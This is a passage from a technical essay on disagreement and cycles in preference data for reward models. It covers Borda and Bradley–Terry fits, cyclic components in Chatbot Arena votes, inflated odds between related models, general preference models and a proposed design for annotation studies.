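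*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that voters in an election choose from a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write a vast number of related responses and changes while developers are still collecting data. The pairs that annotators see are therefore not a random sample of a fixed set, and the exact Borda result holds only approximately in practice.

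Binary choices also don't record how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which aids low-income students. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by one unit for the 80% of users who don't need it and raises it by ten units for the 20% who do. Including it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

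They propose giving each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. A response that some annotators love and others hate should get a wide distribution, and one that everybody finds mediocre a narrow one. The researchers summarise the result with r², the share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between responses' means. The rest is their estimate of the effect of hidden context.

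In HH-RLHF, some annotators judged which response was more helpful and others judged harm. The version of the model that predicts means and standard deviations had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. The model was not told which question each annotator answered, so the drop shows that it can detect a mixture of criteria. But randomly reversing labels should also lower r², because it makes every comparison less predictable. A low r² is therefore a reason to investigate a dataset, but not evidence that its annotators want different things.

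The distributions can be useful even when they don't identify the cause. On responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers, a standard reward model trained on both datasets preferred the harmful response to a safe one 25% of the time. The version that predicts a probability for each score did so 13% of the time when it ranked responses by a nearly worst-case score instead of the average. Its accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

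Zhang and colleagues tested the version with means and standard deviations on MultiPref, where it predicted individual labels only 53% of the time, compared with about 66% for a standard reward model. They then trained a similar model that also used ties and the strength of each preference. It matched the standard model's accuracy and, given a divergent pair and a high-agreement pair, rated the divergent one as more divisive 62% of the time. Chance is 50%, and standard reward models did slightly worse than that. Some disagreement is therefore predictable from the text, which would be impossible if it all came from slips that were equally likely on every pair. But slips are more common on difficult comparisons, and difficulty may be predictable from the text too.

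### Different values or different readings?

People who consistently give different labels may still want the same thing. Suppose Ines and Tom are labeling a chatbot's replies to a tenant, and both care most about getting the tenant's deposit back. If their labels differ because Ines takes "helpful" to mean easy to act on and Tom takes it to mean complete, they disagree about what a word means. But they could agree on what every word means and still disagree about whether it is right for the chatbot to help the tenant secretly record the landlord.

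Anthropic largely let its crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, hoping that diversity and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for less checking. This may be one reason for the low agreement in HH-RLHF. The word "helpful" can itself be ambiguous. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reports that people's preferences between plans for answering maths and trivia questions did not accurately predict which plans helped users. One annotator may choose the plan they would enjoy using and another the one they expect to work.

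Asking narrower questions can reduce the conflict. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. If the error rate was 0.15 in all three cases, the formula at the start of this section implies that the share of opposed preferences fell from 26% to 11% for helpfulness and 16% for safety. But narrower questions may also be easier to answer, and a lower error rate would raise agreement even if nobody's preferences differed.

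The increase also doesn't show whether people had read the overall question differently or weighted helpfulness and safety differently. A developer could find out by asking for separate judgments of helpfulness and safety as well as an overall one. If Ines and Tom agree on which response is more helpful and which is safer but choose differently overall, they are probably weighting the two qualities differently. The developer could then tell them which quality takes priority and ask again. If they now agree, they had disagreed about what the project wanted, but if one of them objects to the priority, they disagree about values. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria and letting them answer "unsure".

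Knowing what annotators noticed can help rule out careless reading. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) analyses HateXplain, a set of posts where annotators highlighted the words that justified their label. On posts that divided annotators between "hateful" and "offensive", people who gave different labels highlighted much the same words. Their average overlap was 0.59, where 1 means identical selections, compared with 0.57 for people who gave the same label. Many pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels, so they had probably not misread the post. They may have had different standards for what counts as hateful, either because they define the word differently or because some take the harm more seriously, but the highlights don't show which.

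A very detailed definition can remove disagreement without improving the data. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose researchers focused on getting annotators to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If a developer defined "helpful" as "contains every step the tenant might need", Ines, Tom and Ruth would all choose the full guide, even though Ines would still rather receive the short answer.

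## Do real preference datasets fit one score per option?

Reward models score every response, and leaderboards score every language model, even when the scores describe the judgments poorly. Researchers test the fit by measuring how much of the data the scores fail to reproduce. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the misfit is statistically clear but small, and the best-documented part of it doesn't involve cycles.

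### Splitting the log-odds

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, splits the log-odds of each pair into two parts. One part is a difference of scores, chosen to be as close as possible to the observed log-odds. The remainder is the *cyclic component*. If $\ell_{ij}$ is the log-odds of i beating j, and $w_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that are between i and j, then

$$\ell_{ij}=(s_i-s_j)+c_{ij},\qquad \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij}=0\ \text{ for every option } i .$$

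The second condition means that each option's leftover advantages and disadvantages cancel out, so the remainder consists only of cycles. With the same weights, the sums of squares of the two parts add up to the sum of squares of the log-odds, so the cyclic part can be stated as a percentage of the total.

Suppose people compare three responses equally often and choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% and A over C 60%. The log-odds of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are then 0.85, 0.85 and −0.41, which add up to 1.29. They would add up to zero if one score per response fitted the data. The split spreads the 1.29 evenly over the three pairs.

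| Pair | Observed rate | Log-odds | Part from scores | Cyclic component | Rate implied by scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 60% |
| B over C | 70% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 60% |
| A over C | 60% | 0.41 | 0.84 | −0.43 | 70% |

The squared log-odds add up to 1.60, and the cyclic component accounts for about 35% of that (0.55). Yet every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C. One person with that ranking would produce these rates by making errors on 30%, 30% and 40% of comparisons. A mixture of transitive rankings could also produce them, because the rates around the cycle add up to 1.8, below the limit of 2. Data can therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model badly even if nobody has cyclic preferences.

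A larger cyclic component doesn't necessarily mean that the majorities form a cycle either. With three equally compared options, a cycle of majorities always gives a cyclic share above one third, but transitive majorities can give any share up to two thirds. If people chose A over B 90% of the time, and B over C and C over A 51% of the time each, the majorities would form a cycle with a cyclic share of 36%, almost the same as in the transitive example. The component measures how much more often a cycle occurs than its reverse. In the transitive example, independent answers would produce "A over B, B over C, C over A" in 19.6% of triples and the reverse in 5.4%, a ratio of 3.6, or $e^{1.29}$.

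Xing proposes that limited attention can produce a cyclic component. In this account, the log-odds of a choice equal the true difference in value multiplied by how much attention the comparison gets, plus any default tendency to pick one side. Suppose A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, but A's advantage is a legal detail that few readers check, while C's faults are obvious next to B. People might choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority picks the better option in every pair, but B wins 64% of its comparisons on average and A only 60%, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first. The Borda count produced the same kind of reversal when a minority disagreed with the majority, but here everyone agrees about what is better and they differ only in what they notice.

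### Arena votes against simulated votes

Xing looked for a cyclic component in 57,477 published Chatbot Arena votes on 64 language models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes), kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, and then kept the largest group of models connected by these pairs. That left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Scores for 32 models can determine only 31 of the 74 log-odds, so the other 43 could depart from the additive rule.

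Even if each option had a single score, the votes would produce some cycles by chance, because 100 votes on a pair give only a rough win rate. Xing therefore fitted the Bradley–Terry model and used it to simulate 2,000 datasets with the same number of votes on every pair. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% across the simulated datasets and exceeded 3.5% in one in twenty. In the real votes it was 4.2%, and a share that high would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.008). A likelihood-ratio test gave almost the same result.

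The misfit is small. Compared with a model that gives every pair its own win rate, the best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and sampling noise alone would cause more than half of that. Xing's rough estimate of the real loss is 0.0013 bits, which for two evenly matched models is equivalent to an error of about two percentage points in the win rate. The scores in the three-response example lose 0.03 bits per comparison, over twenty times as much.

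The evidence also comes from all 74 pairs together. The most lopsided triangle of models was three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable for the largest deviation among so many triangles. Xing therefore did not find three models that reliably beat one another in a circle.

The result depends on how ties are counted. With ties dropped, it holds whether the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But if each tie counts as half a win for both models, the p-value rises to 0.06, and the excess is no longer significant once sparsely compared pairs are also included. Xing suggests that ties are mostly uninformative and dilute the signal. That may be right, but a tie is also a judgment, and the result would be more convincing if it didn't depend on discarding nearly a third of the judgments.

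*Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) presents a general test that doesn't rely on the cyclic component. The test uses a walk that moves at random from each option to options that beat it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of time the walk spends at each option determines every win rate, and the test measures how far the observed win rates are from these predicted ones. Makur and Singh prove that, with n options and k comparisons of every pair, the smallest average departure that any test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{nk}$. Quadrupling the number of options therefore halves this departure, even if the number of comparisons per pair stays the same.

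Makur and Singh decide how large a departure is too large either by running simulations like Xing's or by shuffling the data. To shuffle the data, they find a cycle of wins, reverse it, and repeat this many times. Hamilton and colleagues showed that the two directions of a cycle are equally likely under the Bradley–Terry model, so shuffling should make no difference if the model is true.

Results from one-day cricket matches among eight national teams mostly failed the test, partly because teams win more often at home. American football results fitted well over a few seasons but not over many, probably because the teams changed. Preference data have similar problems, since annotators may favour the response on the left and a website's visitors change from month to month. A failed test can therefore result from position bias or a changing population just as easily as from a cycle.

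### Near-copies

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* tests for one particular failure, which choice theorists predicted in the 1960s. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out that two recordings of the same piece of music differ in only a few details, so the better one should win more reliably than its overall appeal suggests. Language models come in similar families. The paper's researchers sorted pairs of models, before looking at any votes, into versions of one model, sizes of one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then fitted

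$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)}=k_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j),$$

where the multiplier k is 1 for unrelated pairs and takes one value for each kind of related pair. If k is above 1, votes are more one-sided than the scores imply.

The data were 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 1.14 million. The multiplier was 1.37 for versions of the same model (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), which turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. It was 1.26 for different sizes of the same model (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for other models from the same lab (1.01 to 1.19). In one of the size comparisons, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 votes, while their results against the same opponents implied 60.3%.

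One explanation is that the random disturbances from which the Bradley–Terry model is usually derived are correlated between similar models. If two models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, whatever makes a voter like one more than usual also makes the voter like the other more. The shared part cancels out in the comparison, leaving less noise. If the disturbances were normally distributed and uncorrelated between unrelated models, a correlation of 0.47 between versions would produce a multiplier of 1.37.

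The Bradley–Terry model fails here even though the majority preferences contain no cycles. All the multipliers are positive, so the model with the higher score always wins the majority. The same is true of Xing's attention account unless default tendencies are strong enough to reverse a choice.

The researchers checked whether something other than similarity could explain the multipliers.

| Analysis | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
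|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties modelled as a third outcome | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties counted as half a win each | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Separate scores for every week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each model's first four weeks dropped | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Prompts reweighted to match unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Newer votes, April to July 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

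Launch timing is an unlikely explanation. Arena shows a new model especially often after its launch, but unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. The researchers also ran a simpler check, with similar results. For each pair, they compared the log-odds in direct votes with the log-odds implied by results against shared opponents. The direct log-odds were 1.28 times as large as the implied ones for versions of the same model, 1.23 times for sizes of the same model, 1.10 times for models from the same lab and 0.99 times for unrelated models.

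There are far fewer newer votes. The three multipliers together differ significantly from 1, but each is uncertain by itself. Even the main result rests on only 17 pairs of versions and 49 pairs of sizes. Another check, using MultiPref, where the pairings were random, gave 1.47 for sizes and 1.11 for the same lab, but neither is precise enough to rule out 1.

Correcting for the effect moves no model on the older leaderboard by more than three places, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. The correction matters more to a developer checking whether a new version of a model beats the old one. On held-out votes, the log-odds that ordinary scores predict between related models are about 9% too close to zero.

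### More decisive or less?

These results do not fit Xing's account well. Voters with limited attention should often miss the difference between near-copies and so split closer to 50–50 than the scores imply. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports that they split further from 50–50 than the scores imply.

Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model and in 35% of votes between unrelated models. If people who miss a difference call a tie, dropping ties leaves mainly votes from people who noticed it, and those votes will be more one-sided. This could explain why the multiplier for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21 when the researchers kept ties as a third outcome. The multiplier for sizes hardly changed, so dropping ties can't easily explain it.

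Xing's account could also hold if near-copies are easier to compare. Someone reading two drafts of a letter that differ in one sentence will find that sentence quickly, whereas Ines may struggle to weigh a three-sentence answer against a full guide. The newer votes offer some support for this. The multiplier rose by 12% for each standard deviation of similarity in wording and fell by 8% for each standard deviation of difference in length. Similarity in meaning was a weaker predictor than similarity in wording. But if attention can make similar options either harder or easier to compare, the account predicts nothing about Arena until someone measures attention separately.

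### What pooling hides

Both analyses give each language model one score for all prompts and all voters. Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for essays. On code, A beats both B and C 95% of the time, and B and C are equal. On essays, A and B are equal, and both beat C 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model fits each kind of prompt exactly, but it doesn't fit the pooled votes. In those, A beats B 72.5% of the time and B beats C 72.5% of the time, which under the model implies that A beats C 87% of the time, but the actual rate is 95%. The cyclic share is 3.2%, not far below the 4.2% in Xing's data. The numbers would be the same with two kinds of voter instead of two kinds of prompt. With less agreement among voters, the pooled majorities could form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

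Voters can also differ in how sensitive they are to differences between options. Xing reanalysed a visual experiment in which 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. There was a right answer, but a given difference shifted the log-odds of a choice six times as much for the most sensitive person as for the least. If some pairs of models get more votes from sensitive people, the results for those pairs will look more decisive, even if everyone agrees about which answers are better.

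*Similar Models, Broken Odds* grouped prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a score for every topic. In the newer votes, the multipliers rose slightly instead of disappearing. But the topics are broad, so prompts within a topic still differ.

To look within single prompts, the same researchers used language models as judges. Eight models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models picked the best answer from menus of two or three. If similar answers compete mainly with each other, adding a sibling of A to a menu of A and an unrelated answer B should take more votes from A than from B. They compared this with adding another unrelated answer of about the same strength. When they pooled all prompts, the sibling raised the log-odds of B over A by 0.10 (interval 0.05 to 0.16). Within prompts, the shift was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). Siblings tend to do well and badly on the same prompts,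 which probably accounts for part of the difference.

A failure that comes from pooling prompts, as a leaderboard does, would not carry over to reward models, which score a response to a given prompt. The direct evidence is inconclusive. In OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries, the multiplier for two samples from the same model was 1.17, but separate fits gave 1.02 for the training data and 1.08 for the validation data.

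### Predicting new choices

Another way to look for stable cycles is to test how well models predict new votes. If Arena voters reliably preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, a model that can represent this cycle should predict new votes better than one that can't. Cycles that arose by chance would not improve predictions, because they would not recur.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose a *general preference model* for this purpose. It describes each response by several numbers instead of one. With two numbers, a and b, the log-odds of response i beating response j are

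$$\ell_{ij}=a_i b_j-b_i a_j .$$

If b is the same for every response, the log-odds reduce to a difference of scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the pairs of numbers for three responses are instead points spaced equally around a circle of radius 1, each response beats the next one around the circle 70% of the time. Larger versions add up several such terms and can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds. To compare ten responses, the model processes each one once, whereas a model that reads two responses together has to process all 45 pairs.

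On Arena votes, this flexibility barely improved predictions. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports tests on a random fifth of the votes, on pairs of models left out of the fitting data, and on later votes. The tests used log loss, which penalises giving a low probability to what voters chose. The Bradley–Terry model's loss was about 1.05 per vote. General preference models and other flexible alternatives reduced it by at most 0.0002, and did worse than the Bradley–Terry model on the left-out pairs. A six-parameter correction based on which models are related reduced the loss by 0.00096 on a random sample of the older votes, although 0.00091 of that came from predicting ties better.

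When models are closely matched, an error of about one percentage point in the win rate raises log loss by only around 0.3 thousandths, so weak cycles could have escaped notice. But the misfit that Xing estimated, 0.0013 bits, is 0.9 thousandths in the same units. If stable cycles caused most of it, and the two sets of Arena votes are comparable, the flexible models should have lowered log loss by more than they did.

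Zhang and colleagues report much larger gains on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. With a small base model, Gemma-2B, accuracy rose from 74.9% with Bradley–Terry to 82.3% with the best version of the general preference model. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 90.6% to 91.9%. However, each pair in the benchmark has a designated better response, so a gain doesn't show that the new model has learned cycles. The extra numbers may just make the model easier to train. The gain with Llama is also smaller than the spread across the 16 versions of the general preference model that the researchers tried, which scored between 90.2% and 91.9%. Three of them did worse than Bradley–Terry.

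They also used both kinds of model to train chatbots. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo judged the answers, chatbots trained with the general preference model had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons. But those chatbots also tended to write longer answers, and after correction for length, the chatbots trained with the Bradley–Terry model had the higher win rate in 10 of the 12.

### Cycles built from different criteria

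On four sets of cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues found that the general preference model predicted 100% of choices, while Bradley–Terry predicted between 50% and 63%. Bradley–Terry could not have done well on these data, because it gives each option a single score, and no set of scores can predict more than two of the three choices in a cycle of three.

But nobody had expressed these cyclic preferences. The researchers started from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates each response separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and how well it follows instructions. They looked for three responses that formed a cycle when the criterion changed from one comparison to the next. For example, A might be rated above B for honesty, B above C for helpfulness, and C above A for truthfulness. This is the third explanation of the cycle in the deposit example, where answers to two different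 questions ended up in one column. If the reward model were given the criterion for each comparison, one score per criterion would be enough. The experiment shows that the general preference model can store a cycle, but not that annotators produce any.

Zhang and colleagues give further examples meant to show that cycles can arise under a single criterion. In one, three responses describe an arts centre in Mississippi. They argue that some evaluators would prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, while others would prefer C to A because C is more thorough. These evaluators are different people with different priorities. The four published ratings for each response add up to 14 for A, 13 for B and 17 for C, which is an ordinary ranking.

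*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a Bradley–Terry score to a general preference model, because one response may beat every member of a complicated cycle, and a general preference model of limited size can't always represent that. The results were much closer on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark in which the model picks the best of several answers.

| Base model | Bradley–Terry | General preference model (best version) | Scores plus cyclic part (best version) |
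|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

With Gemma, the general preference model's advantage over Bradley–Terry falls from seven points on the older benchmark to half a point here, and with Llama it has no advantage. The combined model gains about one point, but the gain may not come from cycles. Its second part is purely cyclic only if the numbers describing the responses average zero. Huang and colleagues found averages of 0.13 and −0.51 in one of their models, so that part was probably carrying some ordinary ranking information too. Removing one of the constraints on a larger version of the Llama model also raised its accuracy by 0.6 points, so a one-point difference is not much larger than the effect of a minor design choice.

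### Removing cycles

If cycles are mostly errors, deleting them should improve decisions. Hu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with language models as judges in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (2024). When GPT-4o compared ten answers to each problem, its verdicts contained at least one cycle for 64% of programming problems and 38% of maths problems.

Those percentages may exaggerate the judge's inconsistency. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and only nine of those pairs are answers next to each other in a ranking. A single mistake on any of the other 36 creates a cycle. If GPT-4o had a true ranking and picked a winner from every pair, an error rate of about 3% would produce cycles for 64% of problems.

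Hu and colleagues treated each verdict as an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the strength of the preference. They then eliminated all cycles by removing arrows with the smallest total weight they could find, and picked the top answer from the resulting ranking. Across five benchmarks, this raised the average score of the selected answers by 0.9 to 2.0 points for single judges. For three small judges combined, the average score rose from 54.9% to 56.1%, compared with 53.7% for choosing the answer with the most votes.

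This supports the view that the judges' cycles were mostly mistakes, but four of the five benchmarks test things like maths, programming and factual questions, where some answers are right and others wrong. A cycle there must contain at least one wrong verdict. The method's mathematical guarantee also assumes a true ranking that each judge reports with random errors. But the annotator with the coverage rule has three equally firm preferences. The method would give them equal weights, delete one arbitrarily and report a clear winner.

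### Asking a language model many times

Arena visitors usually judge a pair of answers only once. A language model can judge the same pair hundreds of times without remembering its earlier verdicts, so researchers can estimate its choice rates much more precisely. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did this with seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared jokes, people to sacrifice in a traffic accident, the populations of US cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in both orders, with four wordings and random labels for the options.

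The researchers measured violations of strong stochastic transitivity. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, they should choose A over C at least 70% of the time, so a rate of 60% is a violation of 10 points. The researchers compared the average violation with what one set of scores would produce by chance, without assuming the Bradley–Terry curve for converting scores into choice rates. Nearly every combination of model and task had significantly larger violations. When the wording and order of the options were held fixed, every combination did, so neither position bias nor the averaging of different prompts can explain the result.

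Chawla and colleagues' test assumes the same kind of noise for every item, so it doesn't support their conclusion that no single ordering can explain the choices, whatever the noise. One fixed ranking can also produce such violations if some pairs are harder to judge than others, as when Ines guessed between A and C. Some violations do look like real cycles. The model GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. But the researchers picked this example from nearly 20,000 possible triples.

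Their explanation is that a language model switches between several transitive orderings, perhaps because it learned from many authors and annotators. They report that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, with an allowance for random guesses, predicted new choices better than a single Bradley–Terry model. For the traffic dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for a crowd of human participants.

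Cities have only one correct order by population, and one ordering was enough to describe each Gemma model's answers. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers took about three orderings, and OLMo 3 7B's took nearly five. The extra orderings can't represent different values, because the question isn't about values. They may reflect different cues, such as how famous a city is, or errors that are more common on some pairs than others. So when a mixture model finds several orderings in a language model's choices of whom to sacrifice, that isn't enough to show that the language model holds several moral views.

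## What data would tell the explanations apart?

Fitting a more flexible model rarely shows why labels conflict, because several explanations can predict the same choice rates. If Ines picks C over A once, a thousand labels from other people would show how common her choice is but not why she made it. To find out why, a developer has to ask her again, changing one thing at a time.

### What choices alone can't show

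In symbols, Xing's attention account gives the log-odds of choosing option i over option j as

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}(v_i-v_j),$$

where v is value, β is attention and η is the default tendency to pick one side. If people choose A over B 60% of the time, the log-odds are 0.4, which could be

$$0+1\times 0.4 \quad\text{(A is slightly better, and people attend fully)}$$

$$0+0.1\times 4 \quad\text{(A is much better, but people barely notice).}$$

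B could even be better than A by 1, if a default tendency of 1.4 favoured A. Xing proves that, if every pair can have its own default, any values will fit any choice rates. Without defaults, any values that rank the options in the same order as the majorities will fit, because attention can make up for gaps of the wrong size. We can then infer the order of the options from people's choices, but not how far apart they are. More labels make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but don't show which explanation is right. Halving people's attention also roughly quadruples the minimum number of labels needed to tell which of two similar options is better.

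Pairwise choice rates also can't show whether people who like one response tend to like another. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but half of people put C first and the other half put C last. All three pairs then split 50–50, just as they would if people's tastes for the three were unrelated. But if people pick the best of all three, C gets half of the votes in this example and a third if tastes are unrelated. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that when the options' values vary between people according to a normal distribution, infinitely many patterns of correlation give the same pairwise rates, but only one fits the best-of-three choices.

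The practical gain from best-of-three choices may be small. On real ratings of films and jokes and rankings of sushi, the paper's model predicted choices better when fitted to best-of-three choices than to pairs, but hardly better than a standard model that ignores correlations. The theorem also concerns choice rates from anonymous people. If one person judges all three pairs, their answers together give their ranking, apart from errors, so recording who gave each label can serve the same purpose as collecting best-of-three choices.

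Choices between two options may also depend on what else is available, as they do with decoys. Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, calculated how much data a test needs to detect any such dependence. Ten responses can form 45 pairs but 1,013 menus, or sets of two or more responses to choose from. If the test has to cover every menu, the minimum number of choices to collect roughly doubles with every two responses added. If it covers only pairs, the minimum grows in proportion to the number of responses. These limits apply to the hardest case, in which the researcher has no idea where the dependence lies. A test for one predicted effect, such as that of a particular decoy, can need far less data.

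Information from outside the votes can help for the same reason. No one can estimate a separate multiplier for every pair of language models on Arena, but *Similar Models, Broken Odds* estimates a single multiplier for all pairs of versions, because the researchers had sorted the models into families before looking at the votes. The paper acknowledges that Arena data still can't show why votes between related models are more decisive. Each voter may find similar answers easier to tell apart, or voters may differ in how much they like features that related models share.

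### Predictions that differ

The table shows what each explanation predicts when a developer collects more than one label. The predictions use an assumed error rate of 0.20 where people have a preference. The percentages in the first three prediction columns are the share of answers that stay the same.

| Explanation | Same person, same pair | Sides swapped | New wording | One person judges all three pairs | Other people |
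|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips, with one shared ranking | 68% | 68% | 68% | Cycle in 16% of triples, same cycle twice in 1.7% | 68% agree |
| No preference, so people guess | 50% | 50% | 50% | Cycle in 25%, same cycle twice in 3% | 50% agree |
| Stable cyclic preference | 68% | 68% | 68% | Cycle in 52%, same cycle twice in 26% | 68% agree if they share the cycle |
| Picking the left-hand response when both are close | Stable | Answer reverses | Stable | Cycles depend on the layout | Agree if they share the habit |
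| Wording changes the criterion | Stable | Stable | Answers shift in one direction | Extra cycles if the wording varies between pairs | Shift the same way |
| People have different rankings | 68% | 68% | 68% | Cycle in 16%, though majorities may form one | 32% agree on pairs where their preferences are opposed |
| A person's ranking changes between sessions | Stable within a session, less so between sessions | As for repeats | As for repeats | Few cycles within a session beyond those from error | Depends on their rankings that day |

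A retest alone would give 68% whether the cause was slips, cyclic preferences or different rankings between people. The developer would need complete triples to identify cyclic preferences, and answers from several people to identify differences in their rankings.

### A design with 12,000 judgments

Suppose a developer takes 100 prompts with three responses each, which makes 300 pairs. Twenty annotators judge every pair twice, two weeks apart, which gives 300 × 20 × 2 = 12,000 judgments. In the second session, each annotator sees 25 prompts as before, 25 with the sides swapped, 25 with a reworded question, and 25 with both changes. The developer randomly assigns prompts to these conditions separately for each annotator, so that no condition gets the easy prompts. All three pairs from a prompt get the same wording, so a change of wording can't create a cycle within a session.

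| Comparison | What it estimates | Precision or expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repeats | Error rate | 1,500 repeats, so agreement within about 2.4 percentage points |
| Swapped repeats against unswapped ones | Effect of position | 3,000 of each, so the difference within about 2.4 points |
| New wording against old in the second session | Change in how often people choose the longer response | 3,000 of each, so the difference within about 2.5 points |
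| Same person's cycle in both sessions, with the wording unchanged | True cyclic preferences | Of 1,000 triples, about 17 from error alone, or 42 if one triple in ten is truly cyclic |
| Repeated dissent from the majority | Real differences between people | 20% repeat their dissent if it was a slip, and 80% if it was sincere |

Dissenters are especially informative because a developer might otherwise discard their labels. If a tenth of annotators sincerely prefer the minority response on every pair, about 38% of those who dissent in the first session will dissent again in the second, nearly double the rate expected if slips were the only cause of dissent.

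The margins in the table assume independent judgments, so they are too narrow. If annotators' true rates of agreement with themselves vary with a standard deviation of five points, sampling only 20 annotators adds a standard error of 1.1 points, which extra prompts would not reduce. The design also can't distinguish a slip from a change of mind between sessions. To help with this, each annotator could repeat 30 pairs within each session, which would add 1,200 judgments and provide some of the data that the true-and-error model needs.

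If each judgment takes two minutes, the original design needs 400 hours. At the $14 an hour that the memory study paid, it would cost $5,600. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a vendor that paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. At those rates, the design would cost between $11,200 and $36,000. That is expensive for a pilot study but cheap compared with labelling a large dataset without knowing how to interpret it.

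Other designs change the responses instead of the question. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers regenerated the weaker output in some pairs to reverse which output was longer, and returning annotators judged 300 of these comparisons. If length affects choices, the better output should win more often when it is longer. But regenerating a text changes more than its length, so the comparison is valid only if the other changes balance out.

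### Combining the comparisons

Each annotator sees each pair only twice, which is too little to estimate that person's preference reliably. A *hierarchical model* uses all the data at once and treats the annotators and pairs as samples from larger populations. For annotator k, it could take the form

$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ over }j)}{P(j\text{ over }i)}=(s_i-s_j)+c_{ij}+u_{k,ij}+b_kx+gz .$$

Here s is a response's score across all annotators, c is the cyclic component that all annotators share, and u is annotator k's stable departure from the average. The position x is 1 if response i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, so b measures how strongly annotator k favours the left. Under the old wording, z is 0. Under the new wording, z is 1 if response i is longer and −1 if it is shorter, so g measures how far the rewording favours longer responses. Choices are still random given these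 log-odds, and a researcher can add a fixed chance of a misclick.

If people have the same preferences, the values of u should be close to zero. If the values vary a lot from person to person, people have different preferences. If one person's values around a triple don't add up to zero, that person departs from the scores in a cyclic way.

The model moves uncertain estimates towards the average. Suppose annotators repeat their answers 68% of the time on average, but only 50% of the time on one pair that 20 people judged twice. That 50% has a standard error of about 10 points. If the true rates vary by only about five points between pairs, the model should estimate roughly 65% for this pair, because most of the gap is probably due to chance.

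*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) uses a simple hierarchical model to analyze seven students' judgments of short stories. Judgments varied more between annotators than between pairs of stories in 12 of 18 analyses, so an ordinary average would have overstated the amount of independent evidence. But the model had no term for an annotator's taste in a particular pair. If one student loved a story that everyone else disliked, the model would have treated that judgment as random variation.

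### How many judgments are enough?

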